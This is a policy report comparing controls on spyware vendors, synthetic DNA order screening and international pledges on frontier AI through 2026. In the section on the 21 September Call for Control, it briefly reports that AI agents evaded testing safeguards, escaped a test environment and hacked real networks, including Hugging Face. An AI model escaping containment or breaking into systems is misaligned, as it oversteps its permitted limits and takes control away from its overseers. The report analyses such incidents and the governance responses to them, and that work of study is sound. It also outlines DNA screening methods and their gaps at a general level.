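The strongest evidence that outside pressure can hurt a vendor comes from measures with legal force. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell them technology. The rating agency Moody's soon warned that NSO might default on its debt of about $500 million. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37. In 2022 the American defence company L3Harris dropped talks about buying NSO's technology after the White House objected.

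The United States then targeted individuals as well as companies. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had used for repression. In 2024 the State Department introduced visa bans for people involved in spyware abuse, and applied them to 13 people that April. The Treasury froze the American assets of Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, and of its founder. A visa ban can matter to an executive who meets investors and attends conferences in New York, but I know of no good measure of how many people the bans have deterred.

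Private companies have also used the courts. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for attacking about 1,400 phones through the app. In May 2025, a California jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $4 million. The judge also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. Losing access to one of the most widely used apps may be worse than paying the damages for a company that sells access to phones. But the case depended on a victim with money and its own engineers, and most targets of spyware have neither the money nor the evidence to sue.

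None of these measures depended on the Pall Mall texts, and most predate them. The code could still help other governments copy the measures, since it recommends sanctions and exclusion from public contracts.

### How the market adapted

Candiru changed its name to Saito Tech and hired lobbyists in Washington to get it off the list. In April 2025 an American firm, Integrity Partners, acquired it in a $30 million deal intended to "bypass US sanctions", according to *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). American investors also bought control of NSO that year. After the sanctions on Intellexa, researchers at the security company Recorded Future saw activity linked to Predator fall and then return, with changes that made its customers harder to identify.

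Resellers help vendors avoid export controls. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes an Atlantic Council study of a market with more than 500 entities in over 40 countries. The Israeli vendor Quadream founded a company called InReach to promote its spyware outside Israel and avoid export controls. A reseller for Intellexa made one sale to Bangladesh through a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. In such a chain of sales, the government that licenses the first sale may not know who the final buyer is. The 2026 guidelines cover brokers and resellers for this reason, but the people who set up these chains are among the least likely to follow voluntary advice.

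The spyware business is also shifting toward the Indo-Pacific. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Indo-Pacific Could Shape Control of the Growing Spyware Market* reports new suppliers in India alongside established ones in Malaysia and Singapore, and attributes this partly to tighter regulation in Europe. Firms would have little reason to move if the restrictions didn't affect them, so the shift doesn't prove that the restrictions failed. But a US blacklist would have little effect on an Indian vendor with Asian customers and no American investors.

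AI could make vendors less important. The 2025 code anticipated that AI would make hacking tools more widely available and harder to monitor, and Starks reports that AI was a key topic at the November conference. A criminal who can get a general-purpose model to find a flaw and write the exploit doesn't need a spyware company. A definition based on companies that sell intrusion tools fits such a model badly, because its developer sells it for other purposes.

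### Buying and blocking

The State Department, a large customer behind the security code, had its own reason to demand restraint, because Blackwater's guards had damaged American policy in Iraq by shooting civilians. Many buyers of spyware, however, intend to use it for abuse. Freedom House's *How Pall Mall Process can help combat commercial spyware abuse* finds that at least 19 of the 48 governments it has identified as pursuing dissidents abroad use commercial spyware. A government that wants to read an exile's messages will not ask for a vendor's human rights certificate, and may well prefer a vendor that doesn't ask how its product will be used.

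Governments trying to restrain spyware have relied more on blocking vendors than on purchasing rules, by denying them suppliers, investors, travel and access to the American market. Unlike a purchasing rule, blocking can affect a company that doesn't want to sell to the United States, as long as the company still needs American technology or money. But it gives officials less information about how a vendor behaves. A buyer can require audits and incident reports in a contract, while officials who blacklist a vendor usually have to wait until researchers find its software on a victim's phone. A blacklisted vendor also has no reason to improve unless it believes that doing so will get it off the list.

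Blocking also depends on whether the government wants to use the product itself. Paragon, a vendor founded in Israel that promotes itself as ethical, signed a $2 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement in 2024, and the agency reactivated it in 2025. Earlier in 2025, Paragon had cut ties with its Italian customers after a scandal over the targeting of journalists and activists. The 2026 guidelines now recommend a similar response, but Paragon acted only once the affair was public. In August 2026 the Trump administration went further and authorised vetted American companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, according to *L'administration Trump fait appel à des sociétés privées*, a French news report.

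These contracts could give Washington the same leverage as a buyer that it had over embassy guards. It could require every hacking contractor to follow the industry guidelines and submit to inspection, and firms like Paragon would probably agree. Washington would have no more influence over vendors that depend on other customers than it had over Wagner.

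## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA began screening their orders before any government asked them to, unlike private security firms, which accepted inspections under pressure from a large customer. The DNA companies agreed on a shared protocol almost a year before the first official guidance. Governments are still trying to extend that protocol to the companies that ignore it.

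### What the companies sell and check

DNA carries genetic instructions in a sequence of four types of chemical unit, usually written as letters. A laboratory that needs a particular sequence can send the letters to a supplier, which builds the molecule and ships it. Some suppliers sell only short pieces, while others sell whole genes. Most customers order DNA for ordinary work such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests, and some of that work requires sequences from dangerous pathogens.

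EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) explains that a segment of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself, but a skilled person might use it to reconstruct a virus or make another microbe more dangerous. In 2002, scientists in New York State showed they could make infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA without starting from a live sample. Governments had mostly protected the public by controlling who could hold samples of dangerous pathogens, and synthesis offered a way around those controls.

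In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (Gammack), a DNA company executive describes two checks. The supplier first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use. For example, a university vaccine group and an unknown firm with a residential address might order the same viral gene. The supplier can fill the university group's order after confirming that the group exists and studies that virus. It should refuse the firm's order if it can't establish who the firm is or why it wants the gene.

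### How rival companies reached one protocol

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of DNA orders to Blue Heron, an American company that was among the first to do it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the company agreed to test a program called Blackwatch, which compared orders with the genomes of pathogens regulated by the US government. The program did not send orders to an outside database, so customers' designs stayed confidential.

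The companies also wanted to prevent clumsy laws. In 2004, Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus to include anything with more than 85 per cent of its gene sequence. Like the missile regime's payload limit, this precise threshold covered some of the wrong things, arguably including the related, much safer virus used in the smallpox vaccine. A supplier filling a vaccine researcher's order could therefore worry about abetting a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years.

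In June 2006, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to have a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer and worked with the FBI on a procedure for reporting suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

A separate group of German companies drafted a code under which software would find the closest known match to each order and an expert would examine it. The experts' time was expensive. In 2009, two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper method in which software would compare orders with a preselected, continually updated list of dangerous sequences, without an expert. The journal Nature called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the new method was weaker than what many companies already did, and its sponsors withdrew it within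 months.

In November 2009, GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron and two other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The consortium announced its screening protocol in *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The protocol requires members to check the complete sequence of every gene order against a shared database of regulated pathogens and at least one public database. Members must also check customers, keep records and refuse suspicious orders. The consortium updated the protocol in 2017 and 2024.

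### From guidance to a condition of funding

A US advisory board recommended in 2006 that the government set mandatory screening standards and require federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidelines instead, because these would be easier to update and wouldn't need a regulator. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also argued for "soft" governance, on the grounds that regulations are hard to modify as technology changes.

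The result was the US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* notes that the guidance used a different matching method from the companies' protocol and left out short orders. The government then took 13 years to revise it, so the promised flexibility was of little use. The 2023 revision covered users as well as suppliers.

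In April 2024, partly out of concern about AI, the Biden White House issued OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), under which scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened orders. The first stage was due on 26 April 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to seek ways of covering privately funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens is privately funded.

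The replacement came 15 months late, and in the meantime it was unclear what companies had to do. Epstein and colleagues describe Trump's order as countermanding the 2024 requirements. But Ram (2026), writing on 2 October in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still expected a stricter second stage to begin on 13 October and complained that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

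The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the American non-profit NTI, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to monitor what their laboratories buy.

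This is the same leverage the State Department had over embassy guards, and it is limited in the same way, because private laboratories can still buy from anyone. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for a law that would cover everyone, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills in both houses of Congress would do this. The Senate version would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

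Other governments have taken similar steps but are no further ahead. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering a law. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, notes that the European Commission has included screening in its biotechnology bill. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a two-part standard, ISO 20688, that sets basic requirements for suppliers.

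| Rule | Whom it covers | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol | Member companies | Voluntary |
| ISO 20688 | Any supplier that adopts it | Voluntary |
| UK guidance, 2024 | Suppliers and users | Voluntary; ministers are considering a law |
| US policy, November 2026 | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Phasing in, with full force in October 2027 |
| US bills | Suppliers, whoever funds the customer | Not yet law |
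| EU biotechnology bill | Suppliers in the EU market | Proposal |

The American policy could still weaken before it takes full effect. A later president can revise it, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money for everything it has to do in so short a time, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

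### What counts as a sequence of concern

A "sequence of concern" is one that should lead the supplier to investigate the customer. The 2024 framework began with lists of pathogens and toxins that the US government already regulated. As the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains, a sequence was of concern if its closest known match came from something on those lists, unless an unlisted organism had an identical sequence. Dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so without this exception suppliers would waste time investigating customers who wanted a gene that any laboratory could get from a harmless bacterium.

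A supplier can use a list of names to tell where a sequence comes from but not what it does. An unlisted organism may have a gene that makes it dangerous, and a newly designed sequence may not come from any organism. HHS (2023) therefore wanted screening to expand, as knowledge improved, to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The second stage of the 2024 framework would have moved suppliers towards this definition.

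A definition based on function is harder to apply because scientists don't know what many genes do, and they may disagree about which functions are dangerous. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* argues that a phrase such as "virulence factor" is not enough, because different organisations need to reach equivalent decisions about the same order. A working group from the consortium also ran into ambiguous definitions of risk when it tried to build a shared set of test sequences, according to *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*. Under the November policy, NIST will maintain both the list and the algorithm for deciding what is of concern. That should reduce disagreement between suppliers, though NIST will still have to make the difficult judgements.

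AI has made screening against lists of known sequences less reliable. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI design tools had exposed gaps in screening software, and the software's suppliers patched most of them. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many screening protocols may need further patches because of more capable AI agents. Their employer, Sentinel Bio, funds efforts to spread screening, but they accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped.

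The minimum length for screening has changed too. The first stage of the 2024 framework covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA), and the second would have lowered the minimum to 50, the figure in the November policy. Laboratories have become better at joining short pieces into long ones, so a supplier that checks only gene-length orders can miss a dangerous sequence ordered in pieces. But a lower minimum leads to more false alarms, which take up experts' time, because short sequences are more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance.

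According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Science that even the new minimum leaves a gap, because a customer can divide purchases among suppliers so that none of them sees the whole order. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church had proposed a clearinghouse that would look for related orders across companies. Competitors would have to share customer information that they have good commercial reasons to keep private.

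### The cost of screening when competitors don't

Software can clear most orders cheaply, but a person has to examine the difficult ones. In a report carried by KBIA, an American public radio station, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening is roughly fixed.

Suppose a company charges $100 for an order, makes $10 in profit before screening, and spends an average of $2 on screening, or a fifth of that profit. If competition cuts the price to $25 and the profit before screening to $2.50, the same $2 takes four-fifths. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge $24 and still make $1.50, three times what the company that screens makes at $25. These numbers are invented, but *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* estimates a similar cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking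 customers alone.

Gammack says suppliers that skip screening "may win the order". Customers have little reason to prefer a careful supplier, since screening can delay their work and doesn't improve the product. If somebody misused DNA from a careless company, the public would probably blame the whole industry, so that company keeps all the savings from skipping screening but bears only part of the risk.

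A general requirement would remove this advantage, at least among companies selling in the same market. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) adds that a requirement would make screening cheaper through economies of scale. However, established companies may also support regulation because the fixed costs would hurt small rivals more. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, list industry capture of the rules as one of the risks. Free screening software would reduce that risk, and at least one open-source tool exists, but small companies would still need someone to investigate flagged orders.

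### How much of the market screens

In its 2009 account of the consortium's launch, the trade publication GEN reported that the five founders made 80 per cent of all synthesised genes, though this figure did not come from an independent audit. With so few large suppliers, the companies could set the practice for most of the gene market without waiting for a law, and could share the work of building a database. Unlike an exporter of rocket parts, who may have to guess what the buyer will build, a DNA supplier receives the exact sequence before it makes anything.

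The market now has many more suppliers. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says only that the consortium represents "a majority" of the global market. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite a map of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening. Both can be true, because a few large companies can make most of the genes while hundreds of small ones sell the rest. Some suppliers may also screen without advertising it.

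Even if companies that screen orders make most of the sales, a malicious customer can look for a supplier that doesn't. Monrad and colleagues therefore want public information to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Withholding those details makes sense for security, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether companies keep their promises.

National rules cover only part of this market. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins think that American rules could spread abroad, because foreign companies will have to screen orders to sell to American customers. This gives Chinese companies that sell to American universities a reason to comply, but it gives no such reason to companies that sell only within China.

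Some laboratories can make DNA themselves on a benchtop machine instead of ordering each sequence from a supplier. The November policy requires new machines to run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. It does not cover the many machines already in laboratories, Gronvall told Science, and only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. Monrad and colleagues consider it essential to secure benchtop machines, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on this full-time.

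## Declarations and company pledges on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments and companies began making promises about frontier AI in the same few months of 2023, and they have kept adding to them. DNA suppliers, by contrast, wrote their screening protocol before governments had a policy. Hardly any of the AI promises are as exact as a payload limit or a list of DNA sequences. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, notes that many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or "broadly-defined principles". Most later texts also fit that description.

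### Misuse in the Bletchley and Seoul texts

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*, they defined frontier AI as any highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), they were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse, which they did not define, or unintended problems of control. To address both kinds of risk, they promised to identify the risks they all worried about, build shared evidence and write national policies, which could differ.

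The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that those who had doubted an agreement with China were wrong. But the declaration was easy to sign because it did not oblige anyone to test a model, report an incident or hold back a release. The summit also produced a more practical agreement, which did not include China, for what Sunak called "like-minded governments and AI companies" to test new models before release.

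Ministers were more specific in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully assist non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also listed the ability to evade human oversight as a severe risk. The weapons criterion is close to a definition of uplift, but applying it depends heavily on how "meaningfully" is interpreted. If a trial found that 10 per cent of novices completed a laboratory task with the internet alone and 25 per cent did so with a model, one ministry could call the risk severe because the model multiplied the success rate by two and a half. Another could answer that three-quarters of the novices still failed, at a task much easier than making a weapon.

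The ministers therefore promised to work out shared thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. They planned to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris. China attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign.

### The missed deadline on thresholds

The February 2025 Paris summit set no thresholds. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, released in Canada by the Prime Minister's Office (2025), prioritizes access, open models, competition, jobs, sustainability and international coordination. It lists "safe" and "secure" among desirable qualities, along with "inclusive" and "ethical". The signatories commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul but did not take up what was left unfinished.

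Sixty-one countries, including China, India, France and Germany, signed the Paris summit's declaration on AI, according to the Czech news report *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The United States and Britain declined. Vice-President Vance warned that regulation could hold back a new industrial revolution by preventing developers from taking risks. The British government said the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

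At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations initially endorsed a declaration. Britain, China and the United States were among them. The declaration was mostly about access to AI, skills and economic growth, and left security largely to voluntary measures led by industry. It had many more supporters than the Seoul ministers' statement but covered weapons in much less detail.

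Governments missed the Paris deadline for keeping the Seoul promise, and later texts suggest they still haven't kept it. In September 2026, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they did not name a threshold. That November, the signatories of another Paris text were still committing to establish a common framework for evaluating models. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 campaign appeal, had urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, but they had not done so with a few weeks left.

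### What the companies promised

Companies did set thresholds, each for itself. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted in Seoul the day before the ministers' statement, a company:

- assesses a model's risks before and during training and before release;
- states the level of risk that it would consider intolerable;
- explains how it will keep the risk below that level;
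- does not develop or deploy the model at all if it cannot do so.

The companies were to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. Four more joined later, bringing the total to 20. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu and two other Chinese firms, so the pledge covers more of the industry than most government texts do. Each company decides its own thresholds, though its home government may advise. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models, make different decisions about release, and both keep the pledge.

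In July 2023, seven American companies made eight commitments to the White House, including outside testing for biological and cyber risks and protection of model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. Nine more companies had joined by mid-2024. In October 2023, the G7 published a code of conduct through its Hiroshima process on AI. The code asks developers to test whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks, and to look for patterns of misuse after release. Monitoring after release matters because testers cannot foresee everything that criminals will try.

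Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has run a reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. In April 2025 it had reports from 20 organisations. The OECD doesn't audit or grade the answers, so readers can compare companies' descriptions of their safeguards but can't tell whether those descriptions are accurate. UNIDIR's survey of governments on the cyber norms has the same weakness.

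Fraud gets little attention in these texts, although it is probably the misuse that ordinary people encounter most often. *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a Norwegian government speech to countries that support the process, claims that digital fraud now earns more worldwide than the drug trade. A threshold for dangerous capabilities would not stop fraudsters, because they don't need an especially capable model.

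### How well companies kept their pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero on it, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

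The study measured disclosure, so a company that scored zero here may still protect its models. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences from thieves, but outsiders then can't tell a company with excellent defences from one with none. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) applied a stricter test to the Seoul commitments, scoring the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the summit against 65 criteria. The criteria were drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries and covered identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Most of the companies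 had not quantified the risk they would tolerate or said what capabilities would make them pause development.

The two sets of scores are not comparable. A framework can satisfy the rather loose wording agreed in Seoul and still fall far short of the standards in aviation or nuclear power, so 35 per cent is not evidence of a broken promise. The missing thresholds are more serious, because the companies had explicitly promised to state when a risk would be intolerable. Twelve frameworks from 20 signatories is also a poor return on a promise whose deadline had passed. (Stelling and her colleagues work for SaferAI, a French organisation that campaigns for stronger risk management and later signed the 2026 Paris Call.)

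The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a pause in AI development, gives AI companies letter grades. In late 2025, a panel of experts reviewed public information and companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and none of the other five did better than a D. The institute's index covers much more than the Seoul pledge, including whether a company has a credible plan for controlling systems more capable than people.

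These studies mostly assess documents, but one dispute in 2025 was about a company's conduct. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March and published details of its safety tests weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google said it had kept them. The companies had promised in Seoul to be transparent about their risk assessments but had not said how soon after a release they would publish them, so neither side could prove its case from the text.

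Chris Meserole, who heads an industry body for frontier developers, has defended the Seoul commitments as promising. In Digital Watch's *From principles to practice*, an account of an expert panel, he adds that some AI risks could emerge so fast and on such a scale that managing them will take new methods. Outsiders can at least score companies against the commitments, but all the scores above date from 2025, before the incidents that led to the declarations of autumn 2026.

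### Pledges on military use

States can also misuse AI. The main voluntary text on military use is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States introduced in February 2023 and revised that November. States that endorse it promise to use military AI in line with international law, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version dropped this. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

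A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started by the Netherlands and South Korea, has lost support as its texts have become more detailed.

| Summit | Text | States supporting it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
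| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their rivals don't. The advantage those rivals would get is the "gain from a breach" in the earlier calculation.

These texts would cover only part of the misuse that worries other governments. An army that sent an AI agent to disable a hospital would break the Political Declaration if the attack was unlawful. A civilian intelligence service that did the same could argue that the declaration didn't apply to it, although the UN cyber norms would apply to both the army and the intelligence service.

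### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, both limited to non-military matters. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence without recommending policy. The Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs write a summary in place of a negotiated text, so no government commits itself to anything. The UN has planned a plenary meeting on AI for 15 December 2026.

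The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September. It covered AI safety and the risks of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). That topic made sense after AI agents escaped over the summer, but misuse of AI by people will need similar work. The United States voted against the panel, and states will need evidence from a body that both the United States and China trust if they are ever to agree on what level of uplift is severe.

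Two days later France convened a session of the Security Council with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the members that AI could be a risk to humanity "if managed poorly". The Council can impose binding duties on every state, as it did on terrorism in 2001, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution.

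### The Call for Control of 21 September

The session followed a statement by 22 leaders, which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Two signatories are from Finland, and there is one each from Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission.

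The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states.

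The word "misuse" does not appear in the text. The leaders were responding to AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and broken into real networks. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the software repository Hugging Face (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Under the usual distinction, these were malfunctions rather than misuse, because nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. Many of the requested measures would still help against misuse, since an evaluator who finds that a model can break into networks by itself has also found a capability that a criminal could use. But testing a model doesn't show who its customers are or what they do with it. The leaders did not ask for measures to check customers, close abusers' accounts or help another country trace an attacker.

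The text also leaves unclear who would make the testing mandatory. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the leaders urged "binding safety measures", but the statement itself is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency or testing regime and specifies no thresholds. Guterres endorsed the statement the same day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed it at the launch, so the signatories governed almost none of the companies that build frontier models.

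### The White House commitment of 29 September

The next text came from the other direction, with most of the leading American companies and only one government. President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, while Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

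1. internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, in training and in use, for cyber, biological and chemical threats among others;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and problems get fixed;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

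Suppose a company's monitoring software is meant to flag customers who ask for help with a nerve agent, but misses requests in Portuguese. The internal team should find the gap, and if it doesn't, the auditor might. The board committee would then hear about it from someone other than the managers who built the software. This arrangement is sensible, and more detailed than anything in the 21 September statement.

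However, the companies did not agree on what their controls should detect. Each can choose its own tests, decide how much biological ability is too much and hire its own auditor. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or tell a foreign government about an attack. The first layer also covers ensuring that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which again concerns what a model does by itself. The text mentions customers who deliberately use a model to hack somebody else only indirectly, through the reference to cyber threats.

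In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball sees the deal as confirming that the United States will stay with self-regulation, though the signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions of AI governance unanswered. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the White House pledges of 2023, did not sign the Joint Commitment.

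### The Paris Call of 9 November

Six weeks later, President Macron held a remote meeting with governments and companies. Their declaration is the only one of the three autumn texts to name misuse. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with a focus on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They list loss of control separately, much as governments did at Bletchley.

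They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. If they do, a small country with no testing institute could compare two models before its hospitals bought either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an existing network of government testing bodies, would help make the methods comparable. This is the closest any group of governments and companies has come to reviving the Seoul promise, though even with a common way of measuring, they would still have to set thresholds.

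The second commitment makes everyone in the AI industry responsible according to their role. Developers promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, and to accept independent evaluation. The promise to comply with standards requires very little in a country whose authorities have set none.

In the third commitment, the companies promised to give early warnings and to shut down systems when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* describes the warning systems as a way to flag "serious cyber and AI control incidents". That wording would probably cover a gang caught using a model for cyberattacks on hospitals, but it is less clear that it would cover a customer caught seeking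 help with a pathogen, which is neither a cyber incident nor a loss of control. The shutdown commitment is also limited, because Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs have published the weights of some of their models and cannot switch off downloaded copies.

| | Call for Control, 21 September | White House commitment, 29 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
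| Companies | None | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Some absentees | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | Microsoft, Amazon, all non-American companies | United States, China, Britain, Google, Meta, xAI |
| Misuse | Not named | Cyber, biological and chemical threats | "Dangerous misuse", including cyber and CBRN |
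| Thresholds | Mentioned but not set | None | None |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

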